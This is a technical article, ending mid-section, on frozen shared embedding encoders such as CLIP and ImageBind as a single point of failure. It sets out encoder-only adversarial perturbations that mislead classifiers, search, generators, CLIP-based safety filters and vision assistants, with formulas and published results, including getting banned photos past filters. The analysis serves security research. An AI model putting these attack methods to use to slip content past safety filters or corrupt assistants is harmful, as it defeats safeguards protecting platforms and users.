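# Shared Embedding Encoders as a Single Point of Failure in Modular AI Systems

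## What a shared encoder is and how systems are built on it

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a recording, into a vector of numbers called an embedding, which later processing uses in place of the original. Because a good encoder is expensive to train, many developers download a pretrained one, freeze it (leave its weights unchanged) and attach smaller parts called heads, such as classifiers, search engines, image generators, content filters or chat assistants. These heads all depend on the encoder. If someone alters a photo so that the encoder produces a misleading embedding, every head that uses the embedding may go wrong at once.

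A photo-hosting service might pass every upload through one encoder, then use the resulting embedding to tag the photo, make it searchable, generate variations of it on request, block it if it breaks the rules, and answer users' questions about it. Each of these tasks has its own head, and all five heads use the same encoder's output.

### Training on pairs

The best-known encoder of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. They then jointly trained an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors of the same length. In a training batch of N pairs, the images and texts can be combined in N × N ways, of which N are real pairs and the rest are mismatches. Each training step adjusts both networks to raise the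 similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the mismatches. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so a single step involved about 1.07 billion combinations.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths play no part. If qᵢ is the embedding of image i and kⱼ the embedding of text j, both scaled to length 1, the loss for image i is

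Lᵢ = −log [ exp(qᵢ · kᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all texts in the batch and τ, the temperature, controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct text. CLIP averages this loss with its mirror image, in which each text has to pick out its own picture. The loss is purely relative: a photo and its caption need not coincide, as long as they lie closer to each other than to the alternatives. The result is a joint embedding space, in which a picture of a dog on a beach lies near the words "a dog on a beach" and further from the words "a tax form".

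In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) extended a shared image-text space to more kinds of input. They froze the image and text encoders of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and trained new encoders for sound, thermal images, depth maps and motion-sensor readings. They paired each new kind of input only with images, such as a video's soundtrack with its frames, or a thermal picture with an ordinary one of the same scene. Since the images already lay near matching texts, the sounds ended up near matching texts too, although no training pair joined a sound to a text. On a test with 50 kinds of environmental sound, ImageBind picked the right text label 66.9 percent of the time, against 2.75 percent for random guessing. AudioCLIP, a model whose training did include text labels for sounds, scored 68.6 percent.

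The best known of CLIP's successors is SigLIP, a Google encoder trained with a variant of CLIP's loss. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks vision encoders for chat assistants, and versions of SigLIP 2 hold the first nine places.

### Five heads on one encoder

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, describe a typical pipeline as two stages: an encoder maps the input to an embedding, and a downstream model maps the embedding to an output. With several heads on one encoder, this becomes

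yᵢ = hᵢ(f(x))

where x is the photo, f the encoder, hᵢ one of the heads and yᵢ that head's output. The heads can differ in size, training data, developer and type of output. Some take a further input, as the assistant takes the user's question. What they know about the photo, though, they get as a rule only through f(x).

The service tags photos with a zero-shot classifier, so called because it needs no labelled examples of the task. The service puts each tag into the template "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder embeds these sentences once, in advance. For each upload, the classifier computes the cosine similarity between the photo's embedding and every tag's embedding, turns the scores into probabilities and returns the most probable tag. The tag embeddings serve as the classifier's weights, so it has no trained weights of its own. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2 percent accuracy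 this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

The search index makes the same comparison in the other direction. It stores an embedding for every photo on the service. When a user types "birthday cake with candles", the text encoder embeds the phrase and the index returns the photos with the highest cosine similarity to it. Current tools cover more than pictures. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google model that places text, images, audio and video in one space. The model averages its output vectors into one and projects the result to 768 numbers.

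To produce variations, the service needs a generator that takes an embedding as input. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) built one, known as DALL·E 2, in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*. Its decoder is a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The decoder adds the CLIP image embedding to the signal that marks the current step, and also receives it as four extra tokens alongside the encoded caption. CLIP stayed frozen while the rest of the system trained. The variations keep the content and style that the embedding records and change other details. This head is a partial exception to the rule above, because it also starts from a noise pattern computed from the original photo, which carries some detail that the embedding does not. A decoder of this kind can also use embeddings that did not come from images. Girdhar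 and colleagues fed ImageBind's sound embeddings into their own copy of the DALL·E 2 decoder, without retraining it, and obtained plausible images.

Safety filters commonly either apply a similarity threshold to embeddings or run a small trained classifier on them. Of the five widely used image safety classifiers examined in *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), four run on CLIP. One of these, the filter that ships with the image generator Stable Diffusion, uses a threshold and blocks an image if its embedding is too close to the text embedding of any of 20 sensitive concepts. Others use a trained classifier. Qu and colleagues trained 11 of their own, one per category of unsafe content, each with layers of 768, 384 and 2 neurons, or roughly 300,000 adjustable weights. A filter can also check the user's text prompt. The one in *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) is a small network on frozen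 CLIP text embeddings, a design its developers chose because retraining CLIP would cost too much and complicate deployment.

The assistant connects the encoder to a language model. For LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took CLIP's output for the image, Z, and multiplied it by a trained matrix W:

H = W · Z

The vectors in H have the same length as the language model's word vectors, so the model can process them in one sequence with the user's question. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone and then trained it together with the language model, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), an assistant for cybersecurity screenshots, still uses this design, joining a frozen SigLIP encoder to its language model through a small projection network.

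### Pooled vectors and patch tokens

The notation f(x) can refer to different encoder outputs for different heads. Encoders like the larger versions of CLIP cut an image into square patches and compute one vector per patch, called a patch token, and one pooled vector for the whole image. CLIP takes the pooled vector from an extra class token, which corresponds to no region and gathers information from all the patches. Other encoders average the patch tokens instead. CLIP's training loss acts on the pooled vector, and the classifier, search index, generator and safety filter usually use that vector.

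Assistants usually read the patch tokens. A question such as "what does the sign on the left say?" needs local detail, which one vector for the whole picture may not hold. LLaVA splits each image into 576 patches, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), and VectraYX-Vision-1B passes on 729 patch vectors without pooling because small text can appear anywhere on a screen. With 1,024 numbers per patch, LLaVA's language model receives about 590,000 numbers per image, while a tagger on the same encoder receives 768. One exception is the assistant PandaGPT, which takes ImageBind's embeddings as its input.

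The class token and the patch tokens come from the same layers, so a change that disturbs one will often disturb the other, though not necessarily as much. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier attack on the class token alone did little harm to assistants, and its own attack targets the patch tokens.

Some assistants do not fit the formula with one frozen f. According to *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), the developers of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 train the encoder jointly with the language model, so their encoders end up different from any public original. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma 4 family that has no separate encoder. It uses a single matrix multiplication with 35 million weights in place of a vision encoder with 550 million. The other sizes in the family keep frozen encoders.

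### Altered inputs and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model go wrong. In symbols, the attacker submits x + δ in place of x and accepts a limit on how large δ may be:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This means that every value in the image may change, but none by more than ε, the budget. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets a red value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128. Budgets vary between experiments, and results at different budgets are not directly comparable. Mei and colleagues, for example, set 2/255 for attacks on the encoder and 16/255 for a rival method that has no access to it. Random noise of this size rarely does much harm. The attacker instead computes which way to move each pixel to push the model towards the wrong result, takes a small step, trims any change that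 exceeds the budget, and repeats.

That computation requires knowledge of the model, and researchers distinguish three levels of it. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, which for the photo service means the encoder and the weights of the heads. A gray-box attacker knows only the encoder. A black-box attacker knows no internals and has two options. The attacker can build the perturbation on a surrogate model that is open to inspection and hope that it transfers to the real one, or send many queries to the service and learn from the answers. Some papers use these terms differently. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the encoder but not the downstream tasks, which is the gray-box case here.

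The gray-box case is the natural one for systems built on public encoders. OpenAI published CLIP's weights, so an attacker who guesses that the photo service uses CLIP can download the same network and does not need to know how the filter or the assistant works. The attack also takes little compute, because it only has to run the encoder, which can be a small part of the system. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 417 million weights for the vision encoder, about 1.5 percent of the number in the largest model in that family.

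### Two kinds of sharing and two kinds of failure

In the photo service, one company chose the encoder and can replace it. Separate organisations can also share an encoder, and then nobody chose it for all of them or can replace it for all of them. Mei and colleagues point out that LLaVA, Yi-VL and DeepSeek-VL, assistants from different developers, all combine a shared vision backbone such as CLIP with their own language models. When many independent operators rely on the same component, the situation is called a monoculture. A customer may be part of one without noticing. For example, the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 all use the same frozen vision encoder, so a company that upgrades from the smallest to the largest of these changes its language model but keeps the same encoder. Different types of product can also share an encoder. The audio encoder in EmbeddingGemma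 2, a search model, is bit for bit identical to the one in the two smallest Gemma 4 assistants.

A single point of failure is a component whose failure makes everything that depends on it fail. The photo service's encoder is one because of how the service is built. A common-cause failure is an event in which several safeguards that were supposed to be separate fail for the same reason. Suppose the service relies on its filter to block banned photos and on its assistant to refuse to discuss any that get through, and each misses one banned photo in 20. If the misses are independent, one banned photo in 400 gets past both. If the same misleading embeddings cause both safeguards' misses, as many as one in 20 can get past both, and an attacker who can produce such embeddings at will can push the rate higher.

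The two ideas often apply together, but either can apply alone. Two services with different encoders have no component in common, but one altered photo might cause errors in both if the encoders were trained on similar collections of web images. That would be a common cause without a single point of failure. Conversely, if the server that runs the encoder crashes, all five functions stop, but the operator notices within minutes because uploads stall. An altered photo triggers no such alarm, because the encoder still returns a vector of the usual size and every head still returns an answer.

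## Why one altered input can mislead every task

### Two inputs with one embedding

Suppose an attacker finds a small change δ to a photo x that gives the altered photo exactly the same embedding as some other input x′:

f(x + δ) = f(x′)

Every head h computes its output from the embedding, so the heads' outputs must match too:

h(f(x + δ)) = h(f(x′))

This holds for any head h, because a function returns the same output for the same input. If x shows a wolf and x′ a sheep, the photo service tags the wolf as a sheep and returns it in searches for sheep. Its filter and assistant also treat the wolf photo as they would the sheep photo. A head that also takes another input, such as the user's question, gives the same answer it would give if asked that question about the sheep.

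The altered photo also misleads heads added later. If the service keeps the photo and adds a sixth head next year, that head will treat it as a sheep from the start. Retraining the head cannot fix this, because it receives identical vectors for the altered wolf and the real sheep, so it can get the wolf right only by getting the sheep wrong.

The embeddings have to match in the output that the head uses. Two images with the same pooled vector may have different patch tokens, so an image that misleads the tagger and the filter, which use the pooled vector, may not mislead an assistant that uses the patch tokens. A head that receives other information about the pixels, as the DALL·E 2 decoder does through its noise pattern, can still distinguish the two images.

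Many images must share the same pooled vector, because there are far more possible images than possible vectors. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, holds 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. A pooled vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes fewer than 25,000 bits. This argument does not establish whether any image that shares a given photo's vector lies within 8/255 of that photo. It also does not apply to the patch tokens, which for an image of this size come to 262,144 numbers, more than the image itself contains.

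An altered input can usually mislead a downstream model even if its features only nearly match those of the target input. In *Mimic and Fool*, Chaturvedi and Garain (2019) attacked two captioning systems and one visual question-answering system, each built on a different image network. For each of 1,000 photos, they started from a blank image and adjusted it until the network's features for it nearly matched those of the photo. The resulting images looked like noise to a person, but the two captioning systems gave them exactly the same captions as the photos in 74.0 and 81.0 percent of cases. The question-answering system gave the same answer in 87.1 percent of cases, excluding questions it also answered the same way for a blank image. The attack also worked on an invertible network, which by design loses no information about its input, because that network gave dissimilar images similar,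 though never identical, features.

Noise images would look suspicious on a photo service, but ordinary-looking photos can produce near matches too. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) changed each pixel value of a source photo by at most 10 out of 255 to move the network's internal representation towards that of an unrelated guide photo. They did this for 100 random pairs without using class labels. The network put 95 percent of the altered photos in the guide's class and none in the source's. By two statistical measures, the altered representations also fitted in among those of natural images near the guide, so a head that receives such an embedding has little evidence that anything is wrong.

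### Embeddings that nearly match

The argument for near matches needs an assumption about the head, namely that its output changes smoothly. A head is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

|h(z) − h(z′)| ≤ L ‖z − z′‖

For a linear head, which computes the score w · z, L is the length of the weight vector w. If L is 2 and the altered wolf's embedding lies 0.05 from the sheep's, the two scores differ by at most 0.1.

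Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026), in *CANDOR*, use this inequality to limit how well any such head can separate two inputs. Their subject is medical imaging, where hospitals train many small classifiers on one frozen encoder. Suppose a head flags scores above a threshold τ and separates two images with margin m, so that one scores at least τ + m and the other at most τ − m. The scores then differ by at least 2m, which is possible only if

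‖z − z′‖ ≥ 2m / L

Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart, so m/L cannot exceed 0.16. Training the head further does not raise this limit, because it does not move the embeddings.

The bound limits the margin, but a head with a tiny margin can still be correct, and some head can always separate two vectors that differ. The bound also does not cover rules whose output jumps, as every yes-or-no decision does at its threshold. If the sheep scores just under a filter's threshold, the altered wolf may score just over it. A near match therefore reliably carries over a head's decision about x′ only when that decision is not close.

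The same reasoning protects the heads when a perturbation moves the embedding only a little. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved this for linear classifiers. Let sⱼ be the score of category j, wⱼ its weight vector and y the winning category. The prediction cannot change as long as

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (s_y − sⱼ) / ‖w_y − wⱼ‖

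The right-hand side is the gap between the top score and the closest competing score, scaled by the weights. If the embedding moves further than that, the prediction may or may not change.

Nern and colleagues also proved that, for any downstream task, the average distance the embedding moves limits how much an attack can raise a linear head's loss. In their six main tests, the actual rise was about a twelfth to a fiftieth of that limit. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives a related bound for heads whose loss changes smoothly, based on the encoder's contrastive loss under attack. These bounds guarantee that the heads hold when the shift is small, but not that any head fails when it is large.

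### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An embedding attack uses the encoder alone. Its two main forms fit one formula:

minimise s · cos(f(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In an untargeted attack, s = 1 and t = f(x), so the attacker pushes the altered photo's embedding away from the original photo's embedding. In a targeted attack, s = −1 and t is the embedding of content the attacker has chosen, so the attacker pulls the altered photo's embedding towards it. The formula contains no head or task label. Some attacks use Euclidean distance instead of the cosine. This matters for heads that use the embedding's length, because the cosine depends only on direction.

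An untargeted attack moves an embedding away from its original position without controlling where it ends up. That may be enough to make tags and captions wrong, but it is less useful for getting a banned photo past a filter, because the new position may be no closer to harmless content. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks that only raise an encoder's contrastive loss have this limitation.

A targeted attack applies the collision argument by setting t to the embedding of x′. In a joint embedding space, t can come from a different kind of input from the one being altered. Zhang and colleagues describe an app that turns photos into spoken descriptions. The app accepts no text, but an attacker can align a photo with any sentence and influence what the app reads out. They also found that an altered input can lie closer to its target than genuinely matching inputs do. This can happen because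 the contrastive loss is purely relative and can leave genuine pairs some distance apart. An altered photo could therefore outrank real pictures of sheep in a search for "sheep".

Formal definitions of a successful attack vary in strictness. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) sets an untargeted condition on the encoder, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), which almost any change to an image would meet, and treats an error by the downstream classifier as a further goal. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires the altered image's embedding to come within a small distance of a chosen image's embedding, and counts a success only if the downstream classifier also gives both images the same class.

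The results show that the attack depends heavily on bringing an image's embedding close to the target. In the experiments, a network learned to generate perturbations for one image collection and was then tested on others, with results averaged over ten encoders. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the attack succeeded on 61 percent of images in a collection of animal photos. After training on the animal photos, it succeeded on 98 percent, with the same encoders and downstream task. The likeliest explanation is that the generator trained on CIFAR-10 often failed to bring unfamiliar images close to the target. If the classifiers had been able to separate nearly identical embeddings, the generator trained on animal photos should have failed too.

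### A worked example

In a simple example with a three-coordinate embedding space, the text "wolf" has the embedding (1, 0, 0) and "sheep" has (0, 1, 0). A photo of a wolf has the unit-length embedding (0.96, 0.28, 0), which four heads use. A classifier picks the word whose embedding is closer to the photo's, and a search index scores the photo against the query "sheep". A farm's wolf alarm has the weights (1, −1, 0) and sounds when its score is positive. A snow detector uses only the third coordinate.

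A targeted attacker moves the embedding to (0.28, 0.96, 0). The table also includes (0.52, 0.15, 0.84), where an untargeted attack might leave the embedding.

| Head | Clean photo | Moved towards "sheep" | Moved towards the third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (wolf / sheep) | 0.96 / 0.28: wolf | 0.28 / 0.96: sheep | 0.52 / 0.15: wolf |
| Search for "sheep" | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Wolf alarm | 0.68: sounds | −0.68: silent | 0.37: sounds |
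| Snow detector | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |

The targeted attack flips the classifier, the search result and the alarm, because all three depend on the difference between wolf and sheep, but it doesn't affect the snow detector. In the last column, the snow detector is wrong, while the classifier and the alarm are still right. Both altered embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.54 to the clean one, so an untargeted attacker who minimises that similarity has no reason to prefer either of them.

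These numbers are consistent with the bound for linear classifiers. The wolf score exceeds the sheep score by 0.68, and the weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are √2 apart, so no shift shorter than 0.68/√2 ≈ 0.48 can change the tag. Both attacks move the embedding by 0.96, twice that distance, but only the targeted one changes the tag.

### The cost of flipping many heads

When n linear heads with weight vectors w₁ to wₙ share an embedding, shifting it by a vector Δ changes the score of head i by wᵢ · Δ. To change the scores by chosen amounts c₁ to cₙ, an attacker has to solve the n equations wᵢ · Δ = cᵢ, with one unknown for each coordinate of the embedding. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every choice of amounts, so one shift can flip the decisions of any combination of heads. Without independence,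 some combinations of score changes are impossible. If w₃ = w₁ + w₂, for example, no shift can raise the first two scores and lower the third.

The length of the required shift depends on how the heads relate to one another. The shortest solution is a weighted sum of the weight vectors, Δ = a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ, since any part of Δ perpendicular to all of them would add length without changing a score. Let G be the Gram matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢ · wⱼ. The equations then become G a = c, and the shortest shift has length

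‖Δ‖ = √(cᵀ G⁻¹ c)

Suppose two heads have weight vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Changing one score by 1, with no condition on the other, requires shifting the embedding by at least 1. Raising both scores by 1 requires a shift of 1.05, which is only slightly larger. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 requires a shift of 3.16, which is impossible if all embeddings have length 1, because no two of them can be more than 2 apart. In the photo service, an attacker therefore needs a much smaller shift to make two similar heads both classify a wolf as a sheep than to push their scores in opposite directions.

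The formula applies when the attacker needs exactly the changes in c. Often larger changes would work just as well, and the shift can then be shorter. Changing the two scores by exactly 1 and 0.1 takes a shift of length 1.54, but a shift of length 1 along the first head's weights raises the first score by 1 and the second by 0.8, which is more than the 0.1 needed.

For n perpendicular heads with weight vectors of length 1, changing every score by 1 takes a shift of √n, so the cost rises with the number of heads. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, derived a similar result for changes to the pixels of a model with several tasks. To a first approximation, the model's vulnerability to an attack on M independent tasks at once falls in proportion to 1/√M. When every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, their general formula becomes

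√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

Five independent tasks together are 45 percent as vulnerable as one task. If the correlation between tasks is 0.8, they are 92 percent as vulnerable. When the heads have equal length and their scores change by equal amounts, the formula behind these figures is exactly 1 divided by the Gram-matrix cost.

Adding heads offers less protection than this suggests, because a targeted attacker does not need to change each head's output by a fixed amount. If the attacker shifts the embedding from f(x) to t, every head treats the photo as it would treat t. The attacker therefore never needs a shift larger than ‖t − f(x)‖, which is 0.96 in the worked example, however many heads the operator has. Mao and colleagues also trained their networks on all the tasks together, so the tasks shaped the shared part of the model. A frozen encoder does not change when developers attach heads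 to it later, so it gains no similar benefit from them.

All these distances are in the embedding space, but the attacker can change only pixels. A small pixel change δ shifts the embedding by Δ ≈ Jδ, where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each embedding coordinate to each pixel value. An image has far more pixel values than its pooled vector has coordinates, so the attacker may be able to move the embedding in any direction. However, the limit on pixel changes also limits how far the embedding can move, and it may move easily in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the shift needed to flip a given set of heads may be out of reach. When Sabour and colleagues limited pixel changes to 5 out of 255, they cut the distance to the guide's representation by at least a fifth in 99.9 percent of more than 20,000 pairs, though a one-fifth reduction is well short of a collision.

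### From the encoder to a language model

The calculation for linear heads does not apply directly to an assistant, because an assistant passes the embedding through a projection and then a large language model. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two mathematical results about what reaches the language model when an attacker targets only the encoder. The attack is untargeted and works on the patch tokens.

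One result is a lower bound on the change that gets through LLaVA's projection, the matrix W that converts patch tokens Z into language-model inputs. If the attack changes the tokens by ΔZ, then

‖W · ΔZ‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖ΔZ‖

Here the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and σ_min(W), the smallest singular value, is the factor by which W scales the direction it shrinks most. Mei and colleagues measured σ_min(W) at about 0.597 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. At least about 60 percent of the change's norm would then reach the language model. σ_min(W) can be positive because W turns 1,024 numbers per patch into 4,096. A projection that outputs fewer numbers than it receives would have to erase some directions completely.

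The proof is sound for a single matrix, but it does not extend to a projection with a nonlinear step, which can flatten differences. The projection in LLaVA-1.5, the model they measured, has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, so one singular value cannot guarantee how much of the change gets through.

The other result explains why the attack targets the patch tokens. Suppose an attacker targets the class token, which CLIP uses for its pooled vector, and moves it by some amount. According to Mei and colleagues, the p patch tokens then move, taken together, by at most

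(3 + r) / √p

times that amount, where r is a remainder that they take to be much smaller than 1. With 256 patches the limit is about 0.19. The class token draws on all the patches, so an attack on it disturbs each patch only by about 1/p, and p disturbances of that size combine to about 1/√p. The 3 appears because the disturbance reaches each patch by three routes of similar strength: from the class token, from the other patches, and from the patch's own earlier value.

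The appendix derives this for one attention layer without the usual feed-forward step. It assumes that each token attends almost equally to all the others, that the attack leaves this pattern unchanged, and that the layer's value matrix, which transforms the tokens before they mix, has a norm σ close to 1. With equal attention the numerator is 2σ + σ², which is 3 when σ = 1. But Mei and colleagues measured a norm of 1.23, which gives 3.97. The remainder is then nearly 1, and the limit for 256 patches rises from 0.19 to 0.25. That is still well below 1, so this error alone does not overturn the conclusion. To extend the result to a full encoder, they assume that the disturbance keeps its size through all the earlier layers.

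The last step of the proof is weaker. It compares the two attacks at the language model's input by assuming that they disturb their targets equally, which an attacker with a fixed pixel budget may not achieve. It then divides the minimum effect of one attack by the minimum effect of the other, which does not bound the ratio of the actual effects. A valid bound would include the ratio of W's largest singular value to its smallest, and if that ratio exceeded about four, the bound would rise above 1 and rule nothing out. The paper's experiments give better evidence for attacking patch tokens, since on LLaVA-1.5 this did more damage than attacking the class token with the same budget.

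Neither result shows whether the language model's answer would change. A large change in the model's input may alter only features that the question does not depend on, as with the snow detector and the wolf alarm. The question-answering system that Chaturvedi and Garain tested gave the same answer for a blank image as for the real photo on 1,707 of 5,208 questions, or about a third.

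## What experiments on many tasks at once have found

If heads depend on the encoder as closely as the algebra implies, an attacker who uses only the encoder should be able to mislead heads they have never seen. Several research groups have tested this by using the encoder alone to alter images or sounds, then running them through classifiers, search engines, generators and assistants. Performance fell on nearly every task, but by very different amounts, partly because each task is scored differently.

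### Labels, pictures and text from one encoder

Zhang and colleagues tested the widest range of outputs, mostly on ImageBind. For each task, they paired each of 100 inputs with a target, usually the text label of a randomly chosen category. They adjusted each input for up to 7,500 steps to bring its embedding close to the target's.

In zero-shot classification, ImageBind gave 67 percent of the unaltered photos the correct label, and the average cosine similarity between a photo and its true label was 0.29. At the smallest budget, 1/255, the altered photos reached a similarity of 0.57 to their false labels, and ImageBind chose the false label for 93 percent of them. It chose the false label for all of them at 4/255, and the similarity was 0.96 at 16/255. AudioCLIP gave similar results, choosing the false label 90 percent of the time at 1/255 and 100 percent of the time at 4/255.

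For image generation, Zhang and colleagues used BindDiffusion, which turns ImageBind embeddings into pictures. An image classifier that does not use ImageBind then identified what the pictures showed. At 16/255, its first guess was the attacker's target for 64 percent of the pictures, and the target was among its first five guesses for 92 percent. It never guessed the original subject first. The classifier's first guess was right for only 42 percent of the pictures made from unaltered photos, so BindDiffusion's own errors probably explain much of the gap between 64 percent and the attack's perfect result on classification.

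The separate classifier, which does not use ImageBind, serves as a control. When run on the altered photos themselves, it gave the original label to 77 percent of them, compared with 85 percent of the unaltered ones, and it never gave the target label. The perturbations that controlled the heads on ImageBind therefore had little effect on this classifier.

To test text generation, Zhang and colleagues altered thermal images of street scenes to align them with the sentence "A criminal with a gun". They fed the embeddings to the assistant PandaGPT, asked what was in the image, and had GPT-4o judge whether the answer described anything unsafe. None of the answers about unaltered images did. For the altered images, the share of unsafe answers was 68 percent in the results table and 64 percent in the text, a difference well within the sampling error for 100 images. This standard is looser than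 the one in the classification test, because any unsafe content counted, even if the answer mentioned neither a criminal nor a gun.

Sounds needed a larger change before the attack worked reliably. On ImageBind, a budget of 0.01 made 67 percent of sounds take the attacker's label and 48 percent retrieve the attacker's caption. At 0.05 the figures were 100 and 99 percent. These budgets apply to spectrograms, so they can't be compared with pixel budgets. Thermal images were also harder to attack than ordinary photos. In a test with only two labels, person and street, a budget of 1/255 produced the wrong label for 39 percent of images, little more than the 32 percent that ImageBind got wrong without an attack. At 8/255 every label was wrong.

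### How close the embedding has to come

Heads on the same encoder can fail at different levels of similarity to the target. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a black-box attack that learns from queries to the encoder. They first stopped the search as soon as it fooled the classifier. The altered photos then had an average similarity of 0.26 to their targets, slightly below that of genuine pairs. They fooled zero-shot classification 98 percent of the time, but the generator BindDiffusion never produced a recognisable target from their embeddings. When the search ran for 100,000 queries, the similarity rose to 0.37 and BindDiffusion produced a recognisable target 38 percent of the time.

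This is probably because a classifier only compares labels, so it picks the false label as soon as that label scores slightly higher than the others. A generator has to draw the object, and an embedding that only slightly favours the target may not contain enough information to do that. In the photo service, a weak attack could therefore change a photo's tags without affecting the variations made from it.

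An attack's success rate can also differ between search and classification. Lei and colleagues, whose network makes a separate perturbation for each photo, tested their attack on both. When the network had trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked animal photos, it succeeded 61 percent of the time in classification and 80 percent in search. On one encoder the rates were 27 percent in classification and 99.9 percent in search, and on another they were 54 and 34 percent. When the network had trained on the animal photos themselves, the gap almost disappeared, as expected from the collision argument.

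The same attack worked on CLIP. In eight of nine combinations of training and test photos, at least 97 percent of the altered photos received the same class as the attacker's chosen image. The exception was again CIFAR-10 with animal photos, at 68 percent.

Attacks aimed at a chosen class worked much better when each photo got its own perturbation. AdvEncoder, the untargeted attack in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, adds one universal perturbation to every photo. Lei and colleagues tried a single perturbation for the stricter goal of forcing a chosen class. On animal photos, it succeeded 9 percent of the time on average across seven encoders, against almost 100 percent for perturbations made photo by photo. On two other collections, it succeeded 35 and 76 percent of the time. An attacker who wants to control the result therefore usually has to process each image, although this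 takes little time once the network is trained.

### Systems that different developers built on CLIP

The heads in these experiments were mostly simple classifiers or research prototypes. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested more than 20 systems that different teams had built on CLIP for segmentation (labeling every pixel), detection (drawing a box around each object), captioning and question answering.

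Hu and colleagues' attack, Patch Representation Misalignment, needs only a public CLIP encoder. It lowers the cosine similarity between the original and altered versions of each token at every layer of the encoder. They treated the tokens separately because an attacker who does not know the task cannot know which part of the image will matter. The attack is untargeted, and they ran it for 250 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

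The table gives some of the results for attacks on ViT-B/16, a medium-sized version of CLIP. Each task has its own measure, and higher scores always mean better performance on the task. The segmentation score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over categories. The detection score is a measure of precision that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. CIDEr, the caption score, compares a caption's phrases with those in captions written by people, gives more weight to distinctive phrases, and can exceed 100.

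| System and task | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| SAN, segmentation | 54.07 | 6.13 |
| DeOP, segmentation | 48.65 | 5.69 |
| Detic, detection of categories seen in training | 51.10 | 20.12 |
| Detic, detection of new categories | 27.81 | 5.17 |
| LLaVA, captions (CIDEr) | 106.9 | 57.0 |
| LLaVA, question answering (accuracy) | 54.1 | 37.6 |

Hu and colleagues also tried a conventional attack designed for one head, SAN's. It had full access to the system and the correct answers, and it maximised SAN's own training loss. This attack lowered SAN's score to 7.12, but the same images lowered DeOP's only to 37.21. Images made using only CLIP lowered both scores to about 6.

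Disturbing the encoder does not always work this well. Two older methods, adapted to CLIP and run with the same budget, left SAN at 34 and 49. One pushed the features as far as possible from the originals in Euclidean distance, and the other reduced their variation.

In detection, the attack lowered performance more on categories the systems had not seen in training. Averaged over the six detectors, the strongest version left 29 percent of the clean score on familiar categories and 14 percent on new ones. Hu and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, because a detector can draw on its own training for a familiar category but relies on what CLIP learned about matching images and words for a new one.

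The errors also tended to be consistent across tasks. In one example, systems for several tasks all reported a person in a scene that contained none, although the attack did not aim for any particular output. An operator who checked the photo service's tags against its captions might find the same mistake in both and take it as confirmation. Hu and colleagues describe such agreement as frequent but do not measure how often it occurs.

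### Assistants attacked through their own encoder

LLaVA's smaller losses in the table can't be compared fairly with SAN's. LLaVA uses a larger version of CLIP than the one Hu and colleagues attacked, so the perturbation may have lost some of its effect. Two later attacks, VEAttack and PA-Attack, both by teams led by Hefei Mei, used the assistants' actual encoder.

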